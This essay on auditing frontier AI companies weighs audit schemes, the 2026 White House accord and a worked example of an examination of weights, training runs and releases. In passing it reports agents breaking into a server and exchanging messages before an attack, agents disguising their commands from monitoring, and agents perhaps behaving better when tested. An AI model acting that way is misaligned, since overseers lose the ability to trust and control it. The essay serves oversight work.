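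AAL-4 is for readers who suspect deliberate deception. Several independent teams check one another's work. They use logs that reveal tampering and test the computing hardware. They also inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice, make regular unannounced inspections, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need this degree of confidence to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

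They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, though it would leave conduct almost unexamined. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and in January they expected it to become feasible by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with heavy investment in the technology.

### Simple checks at the hardest level

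The levels measure how well an audit would stand up to a dishonest company, so some simple methods are oddly grouped with difficult ones. Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, alongside cryptography and hardware tests that nobody can yet carry out at the necessary scale. But the Navy's field staff turn up unannounced mainly to catch tiredness and carelessness, which are much more common than elaborate fraud. An auditor could visit an AI company unannounced at night or on a weekend without any new technology, as long as the company agreed to let her in.

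Brundage and colleagues offer the levels as a vocabulary that others can adapt, so a company could add unannounced visits or drills to an AAL-2 audit. The methods they list for the four levels don't include staged emergencies for staff. At AAL-4, a team does attack the auditors' own monitoring, but that tests the equipment more than the people who respond to it.

Cost is not a reason to put off examining conduct. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. An audit costing $5 million a year would equal 2.5% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend, on average, to build up embedded evaluation.

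Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough assessment once or twice a year for things that change slowly, including governance, safety culture and incident response. Auditors visiting every six months would have had about a one in three chance of arriving during the 60 days between the first message on OpenAI's software server and the attack on Hugging Face. With annual visits, the chance would have been about one in six.

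They would also send auditors in after a serious incident, which might have worked better. OpenAI's staff found on 4 and 5 July that agents had broken into the server, six days before the attack began. But somebody at the company would have had to recognise the break-in as serious and tell the auditors, and the staff's ability to recognise an incident is one of the things that need examining.

One of the proposal's better ideas is that the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company withholds something without a good reason. A company that refused to list the active keys to its model weights would then be judged no better than one whose list showed that a former contractor still had a key. A company would also be foolish to refuse an interview just because it expected an awkward answer.

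### Internal auditors

Internal auditors could also do this work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes a permanent team inside the company that reports directly to the board. Most listed companies and banks already have such a team. Internal auditors can see secret material without taking it out of the building, and because they stay at the company, they can check months later whether it has fixed a problem.

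They would use four kinds of information. Structural information includes organisation charts and safety policies, procedural information includes internal reports and the designs of controls, and technical information includes logs and computer code. Operational information consists of staff interviews, incident records and internal test results. An internal audit could therefore examine conduct quite closely, but the paper presents these as options for a company to choose from, so a cautious company could limit the audit to its organisation charts.

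The paper also distinguishes three levels of audit. A model-level audit examines the model's behaviour, including dangerous abilities. A system-level audit covers the surrounding controls, such as protection of the weights, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes the decisions and whether the board can oversee them.

Governance audits are the cheapest, because they rely on interviews, documents and process walkthroughs. They can also be badly wrong about what happens lower in the organization. The paper's example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but its staff had not fixed known security flaws, which the hackers used.

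A system-level audit is better suited to finding such failures. According to the paper, it tests whether monitoring produces alerts that people can act on, and "whether response teams can execute containment under real conditions". The second test sounds very much like a drill, although the paper does not use the word. Without a drill, an auditor would probably have to wait for a real emergency to find out.

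According to the paper, the findings of governance audits should stay accurate the longest, since companies seldom change who has authority over what. This is probably true of the authority itself, but people's willingness to use it can change faster. An engineer who has had the power to stop tests for three years may have stopped using it last month, after a manager complained about a delay. Rickover thought procedures began to erode on the day he issued them. An annual check of the organisation chart may be enough, but auditors need to check more often whether people still use their authority.

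More frequent audits take more time from the safety and security staff whose work they examine. The paper describes quarterly or half-yearly reviews as uncommon in any industry and proposes reserving them mostly for the highest-risk areas or the period after a serious incident. It also suggests rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for risks that nobody foresaw when drawing up the year's plan.

Outsiders may not believe a company's internal auditors, so the paper favours a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company runs the work and brings in outside specialists. Those specialists might not see everything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive underlying evidence.

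That may be good enough for judging an argument about a model, but it would be a poor way to examine conduct, because people's answers often differ from the evidence. A manager asked whether former staff have lost their access will say yes, and usually believe it, even if some still have access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length.

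The first layer is the company's own controls. These must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems. In the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all three layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

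The third layer could include an examination of conduct, but an auditor could also satisfy it without speaking to anyone who runs a model. She could plant a suspicious message in a test, see the monitoring software raise an alert, and record that detection is operating as intended. An auditor who read the accord this narrowly would have given OpenAI a good mark on 27 June, because the software did raise an alert. The failure came afterwards, when the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

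A conscientious auditor could read the accord more broadly. She could argue that a wrongly dismissed alert is an unfixed problem, and that the internal team and the board committee are both supposed to make sure problems get fixed. She could also argue that a control includes the person who operates it. The accord would allow this reading, but companies don't have to hire an auditor who takes it.

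Model weights are a bigger omission. The first layer covers what models might do, but the signatories did not mention who can copy them. Brundage and colleagues make information security one of their four categories of risk. The contractor with the forgotten key could keep it while his former employer complied fully with the accord, unless the auditor interpreted "cybersecurity" broadly.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the signatories also did not define who counts as independent, what qualifications auditors need or how they should conduct tests, and did not promise to publish the auditors' reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government.

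Even so, the accord marks a change in the government's attitude. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to this work for their ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters try to calculate how to do the most good and generally favour slower AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit independent evaluators, so the accord may make more difference at the other four companies.

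### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the accord's signatories to discuss carrying it out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarises the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
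| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Somewhat oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards the auditor would judge it against. There may be a practical reason, since a good auditor could help spot gaps in a draft standard. But an auditor who helps write the standard will find it harder to criticize it later.

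Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor from scratch, so the companies will probably turn to firms they already know. OpenAI has presented its agreements with embedded assessors as part of meeting its obligations under the accord. A short deadline can get visits started quickly, which may at first matter more than who conducts them, but there is a danger that the first arrangement becomes permanent.

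The wording of the auditor's task has also shifted. In September the auditor was to assess whether controls and monitoring worked, but in the White House statement, which CNA also reports, the companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". This may just be loose drafting in a short summary. If the companies take it literally, the auditor's attention will move from the controls, which staff operate, back to the model.

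The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards, which examiners badly need. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The electricity companies that founded INPO mostly had local monopolies, so they could write standards together without seeming to divide up a market.

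### State, federal and European rules

Under the accord, its four layers could become law "over time". According to Crowell & Moring, worries about AI safety have already helped prompt state laws that require transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits.

A transparency plan describes what a company intends to do, so a regulator cannot tell from it whether staff follow through. An incident report gives better evidence of conduct because it describes something that happened, but it can still leave out a lot. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack did not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue or who approved the restart. A regulator who received a report like that would still need to question the people involved.

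An audit requirement such as Illinois's goes further in principle, but "audit" can mean very different levels of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues apply the word both to three weeks of testing through a company's public interface and to years of unrestricted access. How well an audit can examine a company's conduct depends mainly on whether the auditor can choose whom to interview and ask for records the company did not offer.

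Crowell & Moring report that new California laws signed in October address the separate problem of who can call themselves an auditor, by creating a process for validating AI auditors. This would help with a gap the accord left open, but it would not extend an audit that only tests models to cover how the lab operates.

New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier SB 53 are also aimed at the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues say their four categories of risk largely match those in both laws, the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice. So there is fairly wide agreement about which dangers to worry about, but much less about how to check that a company is guarding against them.

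The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, makes checking mainly the company's own duty. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a signatory to decide and record who is responsible for assessing how it handles large-scale risks. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The commitment places no direct duty on an outside auditor, and the company decides who does the assessment and how to organise it. A company could use the assessment to examine its staff properly, but it could probably also meet the commitment by just producing a tidy file for the board.

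Congress was considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act when Crowell & Moring wrote about it in October. The firm says the bill includes many of the accord's principles, such as strong internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published its own plan for federal law in June. The plan would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". If Congress took this route, what states require of auditors could become the national rule. That is a reason to get interviews and access to records into the state laws now, while fewer people are arguing about them.

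### Which methods each scheme names

The table compares the methods each scheme names, with the Navy's examining board in the last row. An auditor might still use a method the scheme does not name, if the company allowed it.

| Scheme | Model tests | Tests of controls | Record review | Interviews | Drills | Unannounced visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes | Limited | Documents the company provides | Key staff, about reporting lines | Not named | Not named |
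| AAL-2 | Yes | Yes | Release checklists, escalation logs, past incidents | Staff in several teams, about practice | Not named | Not named |
| AAL-3 | Continuous | Yes | Any relevant record, including messages about safety | All relevant staff | Not named | Not named |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Yes, including hardware | Logs that reveal tampering | At short notice | Not named | Regular |
| Internal audit proposal | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Implied by tests of response teams | Not named |
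| White House accord | Not named | Yes, by any method | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Navy examining board | No | Checks the condition of equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but sometimes only 48 hours' notice |

None of the AI schemes explicitly includes drills, though a drill is one of the few ways to learn how staff act under pressure before a real emergency. Companies already stage attacks on their own computer systems, so the idea would be familiar to their engineers. An outside auditor would mainly need permission to choose the scenario and observe the drill in person.

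The rows also show that one audit can include both model testing and an examination of the lab's conduct, as an AAL-2 audit does. But the tests could easily take up most of the auditor's time, because they are what the specialists she hires know how to do.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the accord's most vocal critics would like to conduct the audits themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two AI developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, because the signatories never said who is qualified to conduct one. The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells the accredited AI assurance she is writing about.

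Her examples are sensible. A firm might help design a company's controls and then be asked to judge them. An auditor might accept a narrow assignment and give a favourable report, which customers would mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the quality of their work. She also warns that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps.

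Another auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The article's summary includes a business argument that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

They may be right despite this self-interest. Careful auditors do lose work when a client can buy a cheaper opinion, and pollution audits in Gujarat typically sold for less than a proper audit cost. But rules about qualifications also decide who can compete. Accountants may write rules that favour firms with long experience of financial and security audits over a small non-profit such as METR, and AI researchers may write rules that do the reverse.

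The researchers have interests too. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared, several of its authors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI has since admitted as assessors. Two others worked at the AI Underwriting Company, which has now joined the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, in offering a combined certification. It pairs a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of a company's AI agents. Desai calls it a promising step, but she describes no comparable scrutiny of the people who supervise the agents.

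The Gujarat case also suggests that qualifications and disclosure will not be enough. Auditors there kept inventing readings until someone other than the firms they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work. Desai's independent quality review would provide the checking, but she does not propose that anyone other than the developer choose or pay the assessor.

Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and the firms that audit them. They also propose a body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. For an examination of conduct, the new body's inspectors could sit in on a sample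 of interviews, or read the same escalation log as the auditor and compare findings.

Desai says an assessment team needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to test a company's controls, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. She is right, but a naval board would also include people who have done the work being examined. Three of the four officers who boarded Duncan's submarine had been engineer officers themselves. An auditor can learn from a textbook what an escalation log is, but someone who has been on call during a large training run will also know which entries people tend to leave out.

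## A worked examination of weights, training runs and releases

A visiting board could examine an AI company in five days if it looked only at how staff handle weights, training runs and releases. In the example below, the company, its staff, its records and the finding are invented, but many of the checks come from published guidance on protecting and auditing AI models.

The company has 900 employees and one large training run in progress. It publishes a safety framework, and its internal rules require two people to approve every copy of its weights. Seven examiners visit, with a leader and two people each for weights, training runs and releases. Four of them have done this kind of work at other AI companies, and the rest are security specialists or auditors.

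Three weeks before the visit, managers send the examiners a self-assessment and complete lists of staff, contractors, live keys, alerts and releases. Everyone knows the week of the visit, but not whom the examiners will question or when the drills will start. As in the Navy, the examiners don't touch any equipment, and a senior manager who knows about each drill in advance can stop it.

The team reads records on Monday and spends Tuesday on weights, Wednesday and Wednesday night on training runs, and Thursday on releases. On Friday it agrees on its grades and presents them.

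| | Weights | Training runs | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 59 copies made in the past year, and every live key | 59 serious alerts, and every pause and restart | Every release and every change to live settings |
| Interview question | When did you last need the weights in a hurry? | What happened to the last person who paused a run? | What would have made you postpone the last release? |
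| Drill and time limit | Suspected theft, 20 minutes | Alarm that calls for a pause, 30 minutes | Withdrawal of a released model, two hours |
| Routine task observed | Two people approve a copy | One on-call engineer hands over to the next | An engineer changes a filter on a live product |

### Weights

Examiners have the most guidance on protecting model weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought level 5 was impossible at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for level 5, written with advice from security staff at AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its goal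 is for companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

The invented company claims level 3, so the examiners hold it to that standard. At this level, RAND expects a company to keep the weights in central, restricted storage and let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND's suggested controls on sensitive actions include approval by more than one person.

The examiners choose 59 copies at random from the storage system's own log rather than from the approval forms, because a copy that nobody approved would have no form. For each copy, they ask who approved it, why someone needed it and whether it still exists. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure extra copy even if the rest of the system is well protected, so the examiners also have the company search its storage for any file about the size of the weights, in case its list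 of copies is incomplete.

The examiners check every live key. If the company has 400 keys and one belongs to a contractor who has left, a random sample of 59 has only about a 15% chance of including it. A computer can compare the full list of keys with the full list of current staff in seconds.

The right number of people with access is harder to determine. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The examiners therefore don't grade the number. They pick 15 people with access and ask each what they last used it for, because somebody who can't remember probably doesn't need it.

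If an examiner asks an engineer in an interview whether he follows the copying rule, he will say yes. If she instead asks when he last needed the weights in a hurry, he has to describe a real event, and she can then look up the copy and the messages about it.

For the drill, the manager who knows about it starts sending a decoy file to an outside computer. The file holds random numbers and is as large as the weights, about two terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take roughly 27 minutes, so the staff have 20 minutes to notice and cut the connection. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would give staff much longer. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, sending the same file would take 200 days.

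Staff must treat the alert as real until the lead examiner tells them otherwise. An attacker who knew the date of the visit might strike that week, hoping everyone would assume the theft was a drill.

Finally, an examiner watches two people approve an ordinary copy. She wants to see whether the second person reads the request before agreeing to it.

### Training runs

RAND's guide is about theft, so the examiners have to rely mainly on the company's own rules to judge what staff should do when a training run goes wrong.

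The examiners read 59 serious alerts from the past year, noting who saw each one, how long that person took to act and what reason they gave. At 20 minutes an alert, this takes about 20 hours, or a long day for two people. They also read the record of every pause to find out who allowed the run to restart and what evidence that person had. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests searching the history of the training code for unauthorised or undocumented changes. Here the examiners choose ten changes made during the current run and ask the engineers responsible to explain them.

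In separate interviews, the examiners give five on-call engineers the same problem. At three in the morning, an agent in a training run has reached a server it should not be able to reach, and no manager is answering the phone. If three engineers would pause the run and two would wait for a manager, staff do not understand the rule in the same way, however clear it looks on paper. The examiners also ask what happened to the last person who paused a run. If she had to defend the lost time in front of her colleagues, they will remember that when they have to decide whether to pause one.

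The drill begins at 2 a.m. on Thursday. The on-call staff receive an alert that agents in a small training run are using a shared server to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. Under a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's, the staff must pause the run unless they can show that the alert is false.

The staff actually pause the small run. Engineers save snapshots of a model during training, so they can resume from the latest one and lose little work. The company would probably refuse to let examiners stop its largest run. On that run, staff could go through every step except the last, but such a drill is easier because nobody has to accept the consequences of stopping.

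The examiners also plant a harmless alert that night, which staff can show to be false by investigating it. If every planted alert warranted a pause, staff would learn to pause at any alert while the board was in the building.

At eight in the morning, the on-call engineer hands over to the next engineer. An examiner listens with a list of the night's alerts and notes anything the first engineer leaves out.

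### Releases

The internal audit paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or about three releases a year, so the examiners can study them all. The invented company also made 40 smaller changes to its live products, such as new filter settings. The examiners read all 40, because sampling saves little work in a group this small. If two of the changes were defective, the examiners would have to read 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

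For each major release, the examiners compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested with that of the model customers received. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The internal audit paper recommends this check. Because the check covers only the weights, the examiners also compare the filters, instructions and tools of the two systems.

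The same paper suggests looking for a decision that the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed, and for any release that went ahead despite an unresolved written concern. A framework that has never changed a decision isn't necessarily useless, since the company may have had no dangerous models, but the examiners would want to know who last used it to argue for a delay.

The examiners also count exceptions. Naval Reactors normally refuses to waive its requirements, and when a waiver seems justified, it usually rewrites the requirement instead. Suppose six of the 40 changes went out under exceptions to the same testing rule. The company then needs to find out whether the rule is badly written or staff have stopped taking it seriously.

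The examiners ask the release manager what would have made him postpone the last release. He should name something specific, such as a test result. If he can't think of anything, the release would probably have gone ahead regardless. The examiners also ask the people who tested the model how they know that customers received the same version.

In Thursday's drill, the company learns that a model it released last month can help people attack hospital computers. Staff have two hours, the company's own limit, to withdraw the model and restore the previous one. They actually do this on a set of test accounts, then list every other place the model is running, including tools used only by employees. The examiners check this list against the records of the company's computers, because a team that is very good at switching off the public service may still forget an internal copy, much as OpenAI overlooked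 one version of its research model for six days.

They observe a small task. An engineer loosens a filter that has been blocking harmless questions, and an examiner checks whether she tests the change, who approves it and whether she knows how to undo it.

### How many records to read

If a share p of the records is defective, each randomly chosen record has a 1 − p chance of being sound. The chance that all n chosen records are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 5% of the records are defective, 59 is the smallest sample that gives at least a 95% chance of including a defective one.

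| Share of records defective | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 59 records include one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

Fifty-nine records are therefore enough to find a common bad habit but not a rare lapse. To find a lapse that affected 1% of alerts, examiners would have to read 299 alerts, which would take about 100 hours.

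A clean sample can still miss many defective copies, and a thief needs only one. If the company made 1,200 copies of its weights in a year and all 59 in the sample were in order, nearly 60 of the others could still be defective. With that many defects, a sample of 59 would come up clean about one time in 20.

The formula also works only if examiners recognise every defective record they read. Suppose 5% of the records are defective, but staff have made four out of five of those look correct. Only 1% of the records then have a visible defect, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 59 drops from 95% to 45%. If staff have made all of them look correct, as with well-forged water tests on a submarine, the chance is zero however many records the examiners read.

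An independent record may expose this problem, which a larger sample can't solve. If a form shows that two people met to approve a release, the building's door records should show that both were there. The examiners also have to draw the sample themselves from a complete list, because they will learn nothing about the night shift if the company leaves it out.

### What three drills can show

A team that responds well 80% of the time is fairly good, but it has only a 51% chance of passing three independent drills (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the board demanded three passes, it would fail such a team almost half the time.

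The board could instead require two passes out of three. The good team would then pass about 90% of the time, but a team that responds well only half the time would pass 50% of the time. With only three drills, no pass mark reliably separates the two teams. Even three passes out of three are weak evidence, since a team that responds well 37% of the time would pass all three drills about one time in 20.

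The three drills in this examination also involve different staff, so success in withdrawing a product does not show that the people watching the training run would pause it. The drills are not fully independent either, because everyone expects another emergency after Tuesday's theft.

The board therefore uses the drills mainly to find out what goes wrong. If the on-call engineer spends 12 minutes looking for the phone number of the person who can authorise a pause, the company has learned something useful even if she finishes in time. The examiners time each step and compare the results with those of earlier visits. After four years of annual visits there would be 12 drills to compare, though many of the staff would have changed by then.

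### One finding, from discovery to close-out

On Monday an examiner notices that four of the 59 copies received their second approval within three seconds of the request, between one and five in the morning. Every copy has two names beside it, as the rule requires, so an examiner who checked only the names would have passed all 59.

The next day she questions one of the people who approved the copies. He says he set up an AI agent to approve his team's routine requests so that nobody would have to wake him. He thought this was sensible and had mentioned it to his manager.

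Four out of 59 is about 7%, but with a sample this small the true share could reasonably be from 2% to 16%, or roughly 20 to 200 of the year's 1,200 copies. The examiners now know what to look for, so they search the whole log by computer and find 75 such approvals. They see no sign of theft.

The company's self-assessment had correctly reported two approvals for every copy, but the managers had only counted names. They hadn't checked the approval times or asked anyone how approvals worked at night. Like Naval Reactors, the board treats the self-assessment's failure to catch the problem as a separate finding.

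The board grades the approvals as a major finding. The rule exists to stop anyone acting alone from copying the weights, and for much of the year it had not done so at night. A thief with one engineer's password could have got a copy by making the request look routine. The company argues for a minor grade because nobody stole anything. It also shows that in 11 of the 75 cases a colleague was awake, expected the request and approved it himself. The board reduces the number to 64 but keeps the grade. This is consistent with Brundage and colleagues, who want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing an auditor's conclusions.

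The company first proposes to remind staff of the rule. The board refuses because people broke the rule when they wanted to sleep, and a reminder would not change that. The company then agrees to two changes. Within 14 days, the storage system will accept an approval only from a person who presses a physical security key. Within 30 days, the company will pay a second engineer to be on duty each night. The head of infrastructure is responsible for both changes, and the head of internal audit is responsible for improving the self-assessment.

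On day 30 the company sends a screenshot of the new setting and asks the board to close the finding. The board waits until day 90, when two examiners return and have an engineer try to copy a decoy file with an agent's approval. The system rejects the attempt. The examiners also check 59 of the roughly 200 copies made since day 30 and find nothing wrong. One of the night engineers tells them about two requests she refused, so at least one person is reading the requests.

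The board closes the finding about approvals. It leaves the other one open until the company writes its next self-assessment, because it can't tell before then whether managers are checking more than names. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, so the board notes that the closure will no longer hold if the company replaces its storage system.

### Labs without settled procedures

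One objection to this design is that AI companies lack settled procedures for examiners to judge them against. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the level 5 standard is only at version 0.1. If a board invented its own requirements, it would be imposing its members' opinions.

The experts agreed about more than this suggests. According to RAND, their views largely converged on levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 they differed mostly over details. They disagreed about basic questions only at levels 4 and 5, where some said that level 3 would stop any attacker and others that nothing would stop the most capable states. Examiners can therefore be strict about logging access or limiting copies, and more cautious about the most expensive protections.

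For everything else, examiners can hold a company to its own rules. This could reward a company for having vague rules or none, so the board must also be able to report a missing rule as a finding, such as when nobody has decided who may restart a paused training run.

The Navy's procedures weren't settled at the start either. Its first prototype reactor, in the early 1950s, had so many automatic safety shutdowns that it could not stay running, and Rickover had some disabled. Still, the objection is partly right about training runs, where examiners often can't tell whether a rule is good.

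### Too few competent examiners

Very few outsiders could do this work, also because the companies concerned employ most of the people who have worked on a large training run. The internal audit paper notes that outside firms are good at planning and reporting audits, but may have less technical expertise than a company's own staff and know less about its systems.

But such a board would not need many people. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each visit took four weeks, including preparation and follow-up, seven examiners could visit all six twice in 48 weeks. A second board of seven would allow for holidays, resignations and conflicts of interest. Fourteen suitable people would be hard to hire, but a few companies could lend them, as American nuclear companies lend staff to INPO.

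Some of the work, such as checking keys or timing a drill, doesn't require rare skills. Examiners could be trained for the rest. Naval Reactors recruits engineers straight from college and sends them to its own reactor school full-time for six months.

The more serious difficulty is time. Seven people working for five days put in 35 days of work, while a sample plan in the internal audit paper allows 80 days for an audit of incident response alone. The board in this example would have to leave a great deal out and would depend on someone who is there all year to tell it where to look.

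### Examiners as a leak risk

A company has good reason to worry about what visitors might learn. Its methods can be nearly as valuable as its weights, and they are harder to secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this kind of knowledge and warns that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

The weights are the easier part, because examiners never need access to them, only to records of who copied the file. For sensitive logs, the internal audit paper recommends a clean room, where visitors can read material on a computer that has no outside connection and blocks copying. The company records everything they do there. It can also give each examiner only the records needed for his part of the work, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only a few team members under a strict confidentiality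 agreement.

These measures can't stop an examiner from remembering a good idea she heard in an interview. The best-qualified examiners have worked at other AI companies, so they are the most likely to understand the idea and profit from it. A board could exclude anyone currently employed by a competitor and make examiners wait a year before joining one, but this would shrink an already small pool of qualified examiners.

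The board's report is also a security risk, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. The examiners should write it on the company's computers and leave the details there until the company has fixed the problems.

These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Admitting seven closely watched visitors would add little risk at a company that already lets hundreds of employees and contractors see its methods, but it would substantially increase the number of people with access at a company that had cut that number to the low tens.

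### Work done by AI agents

The examination relies heavily on questioning people, but AI agents now do much of the work at these companies. An engineer who supervises 50 agents may be unable to explain what most of them did overnight. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

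In some ways agents are easier to examine than people. An examiner can give an agent the same emergency 59 times in an afternoon, which no human team would tolerate, and have a 95% chance of seeing at least once a mistake it makes 5% of the time. Agents also produce a detailed record of their work, though the examiner has to use logs the agents can't alter, since METR found OpenAI's agents disguising some of their commands. But an agent might behave better if it recognised the emergency as a test.

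Agents can also weaken a two-person rule written for human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer approves one bad request in ten. Two reviewers who err independently will both approve only one in 100. But two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both might approve nearly one in ten. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorisations for critical operations involving the most sensitive models. It treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at that threat for later versions.

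For now, people decide what agents may do, and examiners can question them about it. In the invented case, the agent did what its owner had told it to do. The examiner had to ask the owner to learn why, and the remedy was to pay someone to stay awake. Interviews will be less useful if agents grant permissions to other agents without human involvement. Examiners would then have to test the agents directly, and much of the examination would become model evaluation.
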